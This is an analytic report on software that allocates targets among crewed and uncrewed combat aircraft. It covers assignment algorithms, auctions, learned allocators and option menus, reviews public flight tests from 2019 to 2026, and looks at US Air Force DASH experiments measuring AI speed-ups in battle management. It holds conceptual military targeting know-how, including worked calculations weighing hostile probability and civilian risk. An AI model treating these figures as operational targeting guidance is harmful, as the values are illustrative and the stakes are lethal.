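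Some rules make the problem easy. If at most one aircraft may go to each contact, fast exact methods exist, but the rule excludes "both to X", which may be the best option. If all the aircraft are identical, it is enough to use a greedy method, which repeatedly makes the single assignment that reduces the total most. Hosein and Athans prove that this is exact when each further aircraft on a target adds less than the one before. When the aircraft differ, the greedy method can miss the best assignment. In the example, it sends A to X first because that removes 8, more than any other single assignment. B can then remove only another 1.2, whichever contact it goes to, which leaves the total at 6.8.

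Greedy methods and other shortcuts are still attractive because they are fast and usually get close to the best answer. Kline's 2017 paper *Real-Time Heuristic Algorithms for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported a fast method that came within 6% of the best answer on small problems. But there is little reason to accept any shortfall for a formation of the size in this example, because a computer can check every option. Errors in the values and probabilities matter far more than the few percent a shortcut might lose.

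### One computer or an auction

The methods so far require one computer that has every value and probability. That computer might be on the pilot's aircraft or on a command aircraft, and the plan fails if the link to it fails. DARPA's *DBM*, a page on its completed Distributed Battle Management programme, describes much of the earlier work on planning algorithms as designed for assured communications. The programme aimed to put decision aids for pilots and airborne battle managers into each aircraft's own systems, so that planning could continue when an enemy disrupted the links.

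An auction is one way to do this. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm, probably the best-known example. The algorithm has no auctioneer, and the aircraft alternate between two steps.

1. Bidding: each aircraft works out how much it would add to the total score by taking each task, and bids that amount on the best one it can still win. It can go on adding tasks to form a bundle, an ordered list of things to do.
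2. Resolving conflicts: each aircraft sends its neighbours a list of the highest bids it has heard of, who made them, and how recent the information is. An aircraft that finds a higher bid than its own gives up the task, along with everything it added to its bundle afterwards, because those later bids assumed it would be doing the earlier task.

The aircraft repeat this until nothing changes. They never need to exchange the reasoning behind their bids, and they can relay messages for one another. When even this is too much traffic, newer methods such as *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) try to reduce it further.

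In the example, with each aircraft limited to one task, A wins X with a bid of 8 against B's 6. B then bids 1.2 for Y and wins it unopposed, so the auction settles on the obvious plan, at 6.8. A central solver would have found the better plan, at 5.8. The auction makes the same mistake as the greedy method for much the same reason, since nothing prompts A to give up a task it has won so that the pair can do better together. This auction also cannot produce "both to X" unless the designers list "second aircraft to X" as a separate task.

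Choi and colleagues prove that the result is always worth at least half the best possible if the score has diminishing returns, meaning that a task never becomes more valuable because an aircraft has already taken others. In the example, the result removes 9.2 of the 10.2 that the best plan would remove, and in simulations the algorithm has reached around 93% of the optimum. The guarantee does not hold without diminishing returns. For instance, B's closer look at Y may make A's task more valuable, and with scores of that kind some auction methods give very poor assignments or never reach a final one.

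Choi and colleagues also show that their aircraft still reach a conflict-free assignment when they have different pictures of the situation, since the auction only requires them to agree about bids. This is an advantage over methods in which every aircraft computes the complete plan for itself. Those methods need identical inputs, because otherwise A's plan may have B covering Y while B's plan has A covering it.

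But aircraft can agree on the bids and still disagree about what a target is. If A classifies Y as hostile and B classifies it as unknown, A may bid for Y and B may not, and the auction will give Y to A without resolving the difference. Each bid is a single number, so B's classification does not reach A. If the software fails to match two tracks of X and puts it on the task list twice, A and B can each win one copy without the auction reporting a conflict. If the link between A and B is down, each wins X because it receives no other bid.

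An auction also settles on a single assignment, which is a drawback for a pilot who wants options. A central solver can keep the second- and third-best answers it finds along the way, but an auction has to be run again under different conditions, for example with Y removed from the list, to produce alternatives. A sensible design might therefore solve the problem centrally while the links work, so that the pilot has a choice, and fall back on the auction when they don't.

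### Allocators that learn

Since at least 2022, researchers have also trained programs to do the allocation using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. *ARMATA* (2026) describes a neural network that assigns tasks to several agents and plans their routes. It builds a plan one choice at a time, and each choice has a probability. During training, the program compares each complete plan it generates with a baseline. If the plan is better, an algorithm called REINFORCE adjusts the network to make those choices more likely in future. This method needs no examples of correct answers, so it is useful for problems too large to solve exactly.

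The network was trained on a search-and-rescue problem, which involves no opponent, and was scored on the total length of its routes. The paper's comparison includes PPO, a second training method that limits how much the network may change at each step. Route length can be measured, but people have to decide the value of Y. A network trained on the weapon-target formula would learn whatever values its trainers chose, and those values would be much harder to find and change than the 6 in the example.

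*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) goes further and uses a large language model to drive the allocation in the dynamic version of the problem. The attraction is presumably that a language model can take in an instruction that nobody has turned into a number. Its answers need checking, which is fairly easy even though finding the best assignment may be hard. Scoring a given assignment takes a single pass through the formula, and for a small formation an exact solver can show how far that assignment is from the best one. However, the formula can't check whether the model interpreted the instruction correctly.

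For two aircraft or even four, a learned allocator has little to add, because exhaustive search is exact and quick. It might help where routes, timing and several rounds all interact and the number of possible plans explodes. The evidence for that would have to come from situations unlike the ones in training, with an opponent who behaves unexpectedly. (How well machine-made plans have stood up to inspection is a matter for the section on time.)

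### From one answer to a menu

In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a Naval Postgraduate School project, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) observed that most effort had so far gone into collecting, fusing and analysing data. They saw developing options and predicting their consequences as the new frontier. Much less has been published on this step than on solving the assignment problem, yet it determines what the pilot sees.

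The simplest menu lists the top-ranked plans. In the example, those would be the swap at 5.8, the obvious plan at 6.8 and both aircraft to X, also at 6.8. All three commit both aircraft, and the first two engage the same two contacts, so a pilot who is unsure about Y has only one alternative, sending both aircraft to X. In a larger formation with four identical aircraft, exchanging them produces up to 24 versions of the same plan with the same score, which could fill the menu several times over.

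The software therefore has to remove near-duplicates, and someone must define what counts as near. Counting how many aircraft change tasks would be a poor rule here, since the swap changes both aircraft and yet, for a pilot worried about Y, changes nothing. It makes more sense to group the options by which contacts they engage and keep the best of each group. That leaves four:

- engage both contacts (A to Y, B to X), 5.8
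- engage X only (both to X), 6.8
- engage Y only (both to Y), 11.4
- engage neither, 16

The third commits both aircraft, like the first two, but leaves far more value than either, so it can go.

This still leaves out "A to X, B holds", at 8, because "both to X" beats it within the same group. The formula has a built-in bias against holding. Sending one more aircraft to a target never increases the total, so an option that keeps an aircraft back can never beat the same option with that aircraft committed. The remedy is to count the cost of committing an aircraft as well. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of the weapons used as a second objective. There is then usually no single best answer, but a set of answers that nobody could improve on one objective without doing worse on the other, known as the Pareto frontier.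 If the cost is simply the number of aircraft committed, the frontier in the example has three members:

| Aircraft committed | Option | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both hold | 16.0 |
| 1 | A to X, B holds | 8.0 |
| 2 | A to Y, B to X | 5.8 |

This is a much better menu than the top three. The first aircraft removes 8 and the second only another 2.2, so the pilot may prefer to keep B free. If B can use the time to look at Y more closely, the middle row becomes the option that was missing from the first section's example. The designers still have to make "look at Y" a separate task, or the display will show only that B holds.

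Computing the whole frontier takes longer than finding one answer. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) uses graphics processors to improve many candidate solutions in parallel. It includes a weapon-target problem with the same two aims of leaving fewer targets surviving and using fewer weapons. Such problems typically need an answer within a few seconds, according to the paper. On one standard mathematical test problem, unrelated to aircraft, the new method took about 10 seconds, while five other methods took between 18 and 651 seconds.

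Each option on the menu then needs a reason, preferably one taken directly from the calculation. "Best score" gives the pilot almost no information. "B is weak against Y, so B takes X and A takes Y" shows what the option depends on, and "assumes Y is hostile, 80%, one sensor" shows where it could be wrong. It also helps to state what would change the ranking, which here is a value for Y below about 4.6. An exact solver can supply all of this by repeating the calculation with different inputs. A language model can write a fluent reason for any option, even when it chose that option for a different reason.

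Options go out of date, so each should also have an expiry time. Suppose Y is moving away from A, and A's chance against it falls from 0.7 by one percentage point a second. After 17 seconds, that chance drops below about 0.53 and the swap stops being the best option. The software could set the expiry there, or earlier if an aircraft will no longer be able to reach its target by then or a track has gone too long without a new detection. When the time runs out, the option should disappear. In the level-six systems described earlier, however, the end of a countdown starts the action, so a pilot who confused the two kinds of timer could approve an engagement by doing nothing.

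Because the list is recomputed as new tracks arrive every second, the two options tied at 6.8 in the example could keep swapping places, perhaps just as the pilot presses a button. A simple fix is to keep the order unchanged until one option leads by a clear margin. The display will then sometimes be slightly out of date, which seems acceptable if the pilot gets the option they meant to choose.

### What the score leaves out

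So far the example has treated Y as certainly hostile. The easy correction is to multiply Y's value by the probability that it is hostile. At 80%, the value falls from 6 to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The swap is still best, but only just, and if the probability fell below about 76%, the software would recommend sending both aircraft to X.

This correction treats shooting down a friendly or neutral aircraft as wasted effort, but it is far worse than that. If someone rates it as a loss of 30, three times the value of X, engaging Y successfully is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 30 = −1.2 on average, and the best choice is to leave Y alone. If the software had counted A's report twice, as in the earlier example, the same calculation would give +3.9. The result depends on the figure of 30, which isn't based on any measurement and which decent people would disagree about enormously.

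Civilian risk is harder to include because it often depends on what is underneath or nearby when the engagement happens, rather than on the target itself, and the tracks may not contain that information. Escalation is harder still, because the formula adds up the targets one by one, while the political effect of an engagement depends on factors such as whose aircraft it was, which side of a border it was on, and whether anyone had fired before. A commander might reasonably prefer to let X go for reasons unrelated to either probability.

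Designers can put some of these concerns into the software as constraints, limits that no option may break. Ahuja and colleagues mention limits on how many weapons a target may receive, and say their algorithms can easily handle such additions. A rule that no aircraft may engage a contact that is less than 95% likely to be hostile would remove every option that engages Y. A high enough value for Y could outweigh any penalty, but not this constraint. If the estimated probability is wrong, however, the rule may remove or allow the wrong options.

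People also make these mistakes without software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, which both happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. In Belgrade, the planners believed the building belonged to a Yugoslav military procurement agency, and a formula with that error in its input would have given the attack a good score.

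## What has been built and flown so far?

To choose among target options in flight, a pilot needs uncrewed aircraft that cooperate, sensors that feed shared tracks, software that computes target pairings, and a display for selecting one. Flight tests rarely include all of these. Engineers often simulate the enemy and the weapons because real ones are expensive and dangerous, so a report of a successful air combat test can mean that real jets chased simulated targets. Simulation is a sensible way to develop an aircraft, but it makes reported results hard to compare. Published accounts also tend to describe what the aircraft did in more detail than what the pilot saw or chose.

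### Planning with up to 14 uncrewed vehicles

As described, an early programme, DARPA's Distributed Battle Management, came closest to producing a list of target options. It aimed to keep planning going when an enemy disrupted communications links, and held its final demonstration in April 2019. According to BAE Systems' *Distributed Battle Management (DBM) program successfully concludes* (2020), two fighter pilots planned a strike on ground targets with up to 14 uncrewed vehicles while engaging several "smart" enemy aircraft, which presumably means opponents that reacted to the pilots.

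The company's software included Information Broker, which shared information across the team when bandwidth was short, and a planning component that matched weapons, sensors and targets and planned routes. Matching sensors too makes the problem larger than the weapon-target assignment described earlier. With A, B, X and Y, such a program has to work out which aircraft should go to X and which should keep its sensors on X in the meantime.

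With fourteen vehicles and only four contacts, there would be 5¹⁴ combinations, or about 6.1 billion, far more than a pilot could review. The pilots must therefore have let the software narrow the options or used rules of thumb, but it isn't clear from the public account which they did. It describes software that helps pilots "determine the best course of action", which could mean a ranked list of plans or a single plan with a button to accept it. These are levels three and five on the scale of automation from the first section, and the pilot's job is very different at each.

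BAE Systems also does not say whether anyone flew in the finale. The programme had an early flight test, and it later demonstrated its decision aids at three virtual events and one live flight event at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Most of the 14 uncrewed aircraft in the finale were probably simulated, because the company is unlikely to have left out a achievement as notable as flying 14 real ones in one formation. The announcement, published 17 months after the finale, gives no figures for how often the pilots rejected a plan or how well they would have planned without the software. Since the programme ended, the company's research arm has reused the matching and routing software.

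### Two jets and two targets

In 2024, Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa flew tests much like the example with A, B, X and Y. The Aviationist's *Battle Manager-Pilot Commands AI-controlled Aircraft In Real Time During Skunk Works Test* (2024) describes how a human "battle manager" in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29s. Software flew the L-29s through their autopilots, and the pair worked together against two mock enemy aircraft. The L-29 is a trainer that first flew in 1959, and the university had fitted both aircraft with new displays, experimental data links and sensors.

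All three jets were real, but their combat systems and weapons were virtual. The Aviationist doesn't report whether the mock enemies were also real aircraft. The test was the third in a series and the first in which a person oversaw the AI in real time. The earlier tests were on locating targets and jamming equipment on the ground.

The battle manager paired aircraft with targets, and the software computed how to fly each pairing. This reverses the roles behind a target option list, where software computes the pairings and offers them to a pilot. With so few aircraft and targets, a person needs little help pairing them, and the published description mentions no suggestions from the software.

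The battle manager also never had to identify a contact like Y, because both mock enemies were designated hostile in advance. Simulated sensors produce duplicate tracks, late reports or a half-degree heading error only if someone programs them to. A useful follow-up would put three ranked pairings on the same touchscreen and make one of the two contacts friendly. It would also help to know who flew the L-39. The aircraft has two seats, so the battle manager may have had nothing else to do, whereas a fighter pilot alone would also have to fly the aircraft.

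### An area to defend

The US Navy's test of 11 December 2025 again had two uncrewed aircraft and two opponents, but the aircraft leading the uncrewed pair was simulated. *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft*, from NAVAIR, the command that develops and buys US naval aircraft, reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two BQM-177As at a sea range in California. These small jets normally serve as targets for weapons practice. The two opponents and the F/A-18 fighter that led the jets were part of what the military calls a live, virtual and constructive environment.

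Usually, "live" means real people using real equipment, "virtual" means real people in simulators, and "constructive" means computer-run forces. A virtual F/A-18 would therefore normally have a person in a simulated cockpit. NAVAIR doesn't mention such a person, but it credits a company called CTSI with supplying a pilot's interface.

The lead aircraft directed the two BQM-177As to defend certain patrol locations, and they responded as tasked when simulated adversaries tried to enter those areas. NAVAIR doesn't report how the adversaries were divided between the two aircraft. If Hivemind chose the targets, it had a larger role in the decision than software that offers a list of options, because the lead would not have seen the pairings before the aircraft acted on them.

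A person allocated the targets in the Iowa test, and software may have done so in the Navy's. Neither test had software propose targets for a pilot to choose from. Developers will not necessarily adopt this intermediate arrangement on the way to more automation, because a broad order such as "defend this area" can bypass it.

Veronica Wesson, who leads the Navy's project team, called the test the first flight of a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the visual range of its remote-control operator. She described it as groundwork for autonomous mission planning "in the future", which suggests that people had planned this mission. The work had taken 16 months, and an August flight had tested the basic control software.

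Hivemind has since moved on to aircraft built for the role. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind enabled CCAs to fly in formation for the first time and to carry out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. This is progress in how uncrewed aircraft cooperate. How a pilot chooses among the aircraft's possible actions is a separate problem, and better cooperation makes it harder by adding possible pairings.

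### One pilot and one uncrewed jet

In most publicly reported flights with a fighter pilot in charge, the pilot has commanded a single uncrewed aircraft. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over a Nevada test range used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics uncrewed jet. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) called the flight a first for the Air Force's uncrewed wingman effort. Lockheed Martin (2025), which makes the F-22, said the pilot sent "control directions" through an open interface in the cockpit, and presented the flight as a step towards single-seat fighters that direct uncrewed aircraft.

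The tablet worked with a module on the F-22 called GRACE. According to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, GRACE has an open design that makes it easier to add new software to the aircraft. A program that computes pairings may come from a different company than the fighter, and without such a design it would have no way to show the pilot its results.

In early 2026 an F-22 again directed an MQ-20, this time from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Pairs F-22 Fighter with MQ-20 Combat Drone* reports that the tasks went beyond manoeuvres and waypoints to include a combat air patrol and a sequence for engaging an airborne threat. These tasks leave more to the software than an order to fly to a waypoint does. It selects the route on a patrol, and after an order to engage it determines most of what follows until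 the pilot intervenes.

ESD's *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026) describes another flight, in which the MQ-20 also passed track data to an F-35. The flight demonstrated the sharing on which a common picture depends. But the tracks came from ADS-B, the system by which airliners and many other aircraft broadcast their own identity and position. These are about the easiest kind of track to obtain, and an opponent would not broadcast this information.

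The MQ-20 had stood in for a CCA in tests for more than five years. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an actual CCA, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury prototype. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the pilot gave the aircraft "high-level directives" and did not fly it. ExecutiveGov adds that the Fury's own software interpreted the orders and turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

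The Air Force compared the F-22 pilot to a quarterback, who directs the attack in American football, usually using plays that coaches have drawn up beforehand. If the pilot's directives also came from a fixed set, whoever wrote the set had already limited the pilot's choice, much as the rule for shortening a target list does. The Air Force has not published the directives. It also did not say which manoeuvres the aircraft flew, which combat tasks it simulated or which autonomy software it used, as Singsit (2026) notes in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

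With one uncrewed aircraft there is very little to allocate. ExecutiveGov's account mentions no computed list, and the flight did not need one.

The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which took part in the October flight, has also run an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards. In *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the Air Force presents that exercise as a trial of its new way of acquiring weapons, so it is more relevant to the programme's schedule than to how pilots choose targets.

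### Real missiles and digital targets

Weapons tests cover a later step, whether an uncrewed aircraft can release a missile on command. The Fury fired a missile at a simulated target in July 2026. In November, the other new CCA, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance, also fired one, over the Mojave Desert (Airforce Technology, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). The missile was real, but *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (Stassis, 2026) describes the target as digital.

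The Air Force had worked up to this in stages, first flying the Vengeance with inert weapons so that engineers could check its handling and the data link between the aircraft and the weapon. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes an Air Force statement that another aim was to make sure the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely. The operator may not have been a fighter pilot in the same formation, and Airforce Technology doesn't report where the operator was.

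The test team sets a digital target's position and identity, so firing at one is good evidence that a command leads to a launch but doesn't test how the target is chosen. Rogoway notes that Turkey and Australia had already carried out similar firings. Turkey's Kizilelma shot down an aerial target, and the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed for the Australian air force, fired its missile in December 2025. A physical target is a harder test of the missile and the sensors that guide it, but it still doesn't test the choice of target, because everyone on the range knows what the target is before take-off.

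### Advice from a machine battle manager

In August 2025 the US Air Force and Navy tested Starsage, software from the company Raft that communicates with the pilots of crewed fighters and does part of an air battle manager's job. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* reports that pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s used it during a joint exercise.

The outputs described in the article are closer to information than to directions, despite the headline. After the pilots checked in, Starsage compared their reports with the day's mission schedule and its sensor feed, then announced that enough aircraft were airborne and ready. When pilots later asked about threats, it gave a "picture call", a short description of the enemy's formation. It reported a single "heavy" group (radio code for three or more aircraft) with five adversaries.

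The scenarios used real fighters and a simulated sensor feed. A human battle manager monitored every scenario, and pilots could tell Starsage to bring in a person. The article doesn't describe Starsage pairing any aircraft with a target or offering a pilot a choice between pairings.

Of the four functions from the first section, Starsage automated the analysis of information but not the decision. The pilot still depends heavily on that analysis. A pilot who hears "five in one group" over the radio has even less to check than one looking at a symbol on a map, and if two of the five are duplicate tracks, the pilot will plan for more enemy aircraft than there are. A simulated feed contains duplicate tracks only if its designers include them.

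Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, told Fox News that decisions that once took minutes now take seconds and that accuracy also improves. She also said that each pilot can have a separate software agent, whereas a human battle manager has to serve several pilots. Separate agents are a plausible advantage, but the article gives no measurements to support the claims about speed and accuracy. Raft has reposted the article on its own website.

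Mishra also said that the technology would have prevented the 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, which is hard to accept. Investigators found that the helicopter's pilots never heard the instruction to pass behind the airliner because another transmission blocked it, and a machine's transmissions on the same radio channel can be blocked in the same way. She was more cautious about authority, saying that humans should always be in the loop for life-or-death decisions.

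### Emerald Flag and the planned fleet

The test most likely to add to the public evidence had only just begun at the start of December 2026. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for the Emerald Flag exercise, where they are due to work with crewed fighters in a larger scenario. In *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, Trevithick and Altman (2026) found from flight-tracking data that all four landed at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. The Air Force confirmed the departure but declined to give further details of the journey, and had published no results by 3 December.

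Four uncrewed aircraft and several crewed ones would be enough to make target allocation a real problem. But the exercise will provide evidence on target options only if the pilots see them on their displays. The Air Force may well have the pilots just give orders, as in October.

The production plans are much larger than anything tested so far. The Air Force ordered both designs into production in June 2026. It aims to have 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and 1,000 eventually, according to ExecutiveGov. Starting from almost none at the end of 2026, it will need more than 80 deliveries a year to meet the first target. Airforce Technology reports that General Atomics is already building the production version with its own money while government funding plans advance.

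These are plans, and aircraft programmes often miss their dates. But the Air Force has committed to buying uncrewed jets in quantity before publishing any test of how one pilot would divide several of them among several targets. It may have run classified tests, and it may also expect to settle the question with software after the aircraft arrive. That would be cheaper than redesigning an airframe, but the cockpit would be harder to change by then.

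### China

China's armed forces have shown plenty of hardware but very few test results. The best evidence of flight is a Chinese air force film in which a GJ-11, an uncrewed stealth jet, flies with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D. SCMP's *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone* calls the film China's first public display of its teaming technology, though state television had shown an animation of it in 2022. In the film, a fighter pilot reports that he is "already collaborating" with the GJ-11, which flies ahead of the crewed aircraft.

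Chen, in the Aviation Week report *China Shows Off GJ-11 Flying With Crewed Fighters, Teases New Platform*, is more cautious and sees growing integration "or potential teaming capability". That caution seems right. The film establishes that the three types can fly close together, but a line of dialogue in a promotional video is weak evidence that the fighter pilot was giving the GJ-11 orders, because someone on the ground could have been controlling it.

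China presents the J-20S, a two-seat version of the J-20, as the aircraft to direct such formations. It appeared as a small model at an air show in November 2024, according to *Sky's no limit* (Zhao, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. By September 2025, a J-20S was leading a formation over a military parade in Beijing.

According to *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (Aita, 2025), a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, AI would help the person in the rear seat of the J-20S process information and control several uncrewed aircraft in real time. Adding a second person would address the worry about one pilot's workload more directly than anything the Americans have flown. Chinese officials also said that the J-20S connects to satellites and ground radars over high-bandwidth links. Those links could presumably be jammed in the same way that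 Dahm fears for the US side.

Aita concludes that a new stealth drone at the same parade is probably already in mass production, because Chinese officials described everything on display as equipment in active service. He notes that this means taking them at their word, and the drone went past on a truck. In 2024, many Western analysts did not expect large-scale deployment of that drone family before 2029. Aita thinks China is putting numbers ahead of quality and could gain an early advantage that way. He may be right, but the parade offered evidence that the drone exists without showing the software that would share out targets.

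Some Chinese military writers are less confident about uncrewed aircraft than the parade might suggest. CNA's *The Race for Sixth-Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025) finds that they consider China's autonomous technology inadequate and fear that uncrewed aircraft would respond badly to unfamiliar situations or attacks. Their remedy is to add a crewed fighter. They think people bring experience, intuition and the art of command, while uncrewed aircraft are cheaper, feel no fear and can get closer to a target. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body on whose work CNA draws, has found several teaming concepts in Chinese writings. Analyses of such writings are good evidence of what planners want and think possible, but not of what their aircraft can do.

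Research on the decision itself is also at an early stage, judging by *Operational Paradigm and Intelligent Decision-Making Architecture for Manned–Unmanned Cooperative Air Combat* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026). They describe work in the field as fragmented and propose a three-tier architecture to bring it together. The first tier sets out what air combat demands, the second covers the technologies that might meet those demands, and the third validates them in simulation. The tiers are parts of a research effort, not layers of software in an aircraft. Chen and colleagues tested parts of the scheme on small simulated tasks. They follow American work closely, citing Dahm's paper and Chinese reviews of the US programmes.

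This evidence doesn't show whether the US or China is ahead. US companies publicise their successes to win contracts, the Chinese armed forces have no comparable reason to publish, and either country may have flown systems that it keeps secret.

### How many tests included a choice among options?

| Test | Real | Simulated | What the software did | What the person chose | Left unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
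| Distributed Battle Management finale, April 2019 | Two fighter pilots | Probably most of the 14 vehicles | Matched weapons, sensors and targets | A plan, in some form | Whether anyone flew, and whether the pilots saw alternatives |
| Iowa flights, 2024 | Three jets | Combat systems and weapons | Flew two of the jets | Which jet took which target | Whether the mock enemies were real aircraft |
| Starsage, August 2025 | Crewed fighters | Sensor feed | Described the enemy formation | When to ask, and when to call a person | Measured times and errors |
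| F-22 and MQ-20, October 2025 and early 2026 | Both aircraft | The combat | Carried out the pilot's orders | Manoeuvres, waypoints and, in 2026, combat tasks | Details of the engagement task |
| US Navy, December 2025 | Two BQM-177As | Lead fighter and both adversaries | Flew the aircraft and responded to intruders | Which areas to defend | How each aircraft came to take its adversary |
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Both aircraft | Combat tasks | Turned directives into manoeuvres | The directives | The directives, manoeuvres, tasks and autonomy software |
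| YFQ-42A firing, November 2026 | Aircraft and missile | Target | Carried out an operator's commands | When to give the commands | Where the operator was |
| GJ-11 film | Three aircraft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Who controlled the GJ-11 |

No public test clearly had a pilot choosing among computed target options. The 2019 finale may have, since its system included software that could compute them, but the published account doesn't establish what the pilots saw. In three of the flights, an F-22 pilot gave orders to a single uncrewed aircraft. The Iowa flights are the only ones in which a person in the air is known to have divided targets between two real uncrewed jets, and that person is not publicly known to have had any computed suggestions. So far, researchers have mainly used planning experiments, such as the US Air Force's DASH and MASH, to study whether such suggestions help.

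## How much time is saved?

DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, is a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. In each one, software developers spend about two weeks writing tools for air battle managers, who try them on simulated problems. The battle managers usually do similar work without the tools first, which gives the Air Force a baseline. The claim that Starsage cut the time from minutes to seconds came with no such baseline.

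The experiments follow an Air Force scheme that splits command and control into 52 decisions. The three DASH events of 2025 each automated one of them.

### From possible actions to complete plans

In the first event, in April 2025, software had to work out which actions towards an object on the map were possible, permissible and desirable, from attack to rescue to resupply. (In the example with A, B, X and Y, this step could add "look more closely at Y" to the list.) US and Canadian battle managers ran one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with software made by four companies and an Air Force team. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an Air Force press release (Henley, 2025), reports that average decision time with the software fell to a seventh of what it was without it. The software also responded to more than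 twice as many problems as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate.

DASH 2, held in July 2025, came closest to target allocation. For each identified target, the software had to find the best available weapon system. The options included aircraft, Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the event for *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). When a task arrived, the software ranked the available systems, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose from the list. One participant said the process had taken about ten minutes in the baseline run.

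Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the experiments, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. Not all ten would have worked, and the mistakes were subtle. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Such a mistake is harder to notice than an absurd one, because the weapon and the target both look reasonable and the weather may not appear on the list of options.

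Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, was more optimistic. He said the software made errors about as often as people did, and that fixing one algorithm would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At six seconds per solution, a person would need ten hours to read one company's output.

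In DASH 3, in September 2025, battle managers from the US, Canada and the UK had to produce complete courses of action for problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant outputs that language models sometimes produce. But one battle manager described some outputs as "80% solutions", good starting points that still needed work. Henley doesn't report whether the best tool produced any of those.

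The Air Force then joined the three steps in MASH, the "multi-decision" version it ran in May 2026. One program recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the weapon systems for each action, and a third added the support each pairing needed. Different companies could supply the three programs because software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

The Air Force has published no overall times for MASH. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund says that the analysis was still going on and early trends resembled the previous results. The most informative figure comes from one captain, quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and a week later, with the tool, it finished five or six in that time.

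DASH ran again in July 2026. A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the Air Force's September account, describes software that assessed each run as it happened, whether or not the crew used the companies' tools. The Air Force therefore has the measurements, but Henley gives no times or error rates.

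### Why the published speed-ups differ

The speed-ups from these events range from about five-fold to 400-fold, largely because they measure different things.

| Speed-up | Event | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | DASH 1 | Average decision time with and without the software |
| 16-fold | DASH 2 | Time to make recommendations, with no published start and end points |
| 120-fold | DASH 2 | Time per batch: 960 seconds for three plans, 8 seconds for ten |
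| 400-fold | DASH 2 | Time per plan: 320 seconds against 0.8 |
| "Up to 90% faster" | DASH 3 | Time to generate courses of action |
| 5- or 6-fold | MASH | Whole tasks that one team finished in about an hour |

Breaking Defense calculated the 400-fold figure from Claude's numbers. The calculation is correct, but it counts every extra plan the software produces, whether or not anyone needs it. A battle manager who wants one good plan waits eight seconds instead of 16 minutes, so 120-fold is a better measure of how much the wait shrinks.

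The 16-fold figure is harder to interpret. Dividing Claude's 16 minutes by 16 gives one minute, and dividing the other participant's ten minutes by 16 gives about 38 seconds, both much longer than eight seconds. Ohlund may have averaged over all the tools while Claude described a fast one, or his figure may include the time people spent using the software.

The Air Force also claims a 30-fold increase in the number of solutions, which doesn't match the other DASH 2 figures. Ten plans is just over three times as many as three, and 6,000 in an hour is more than 500 times what a single crew would produce at three every 16 minutes.

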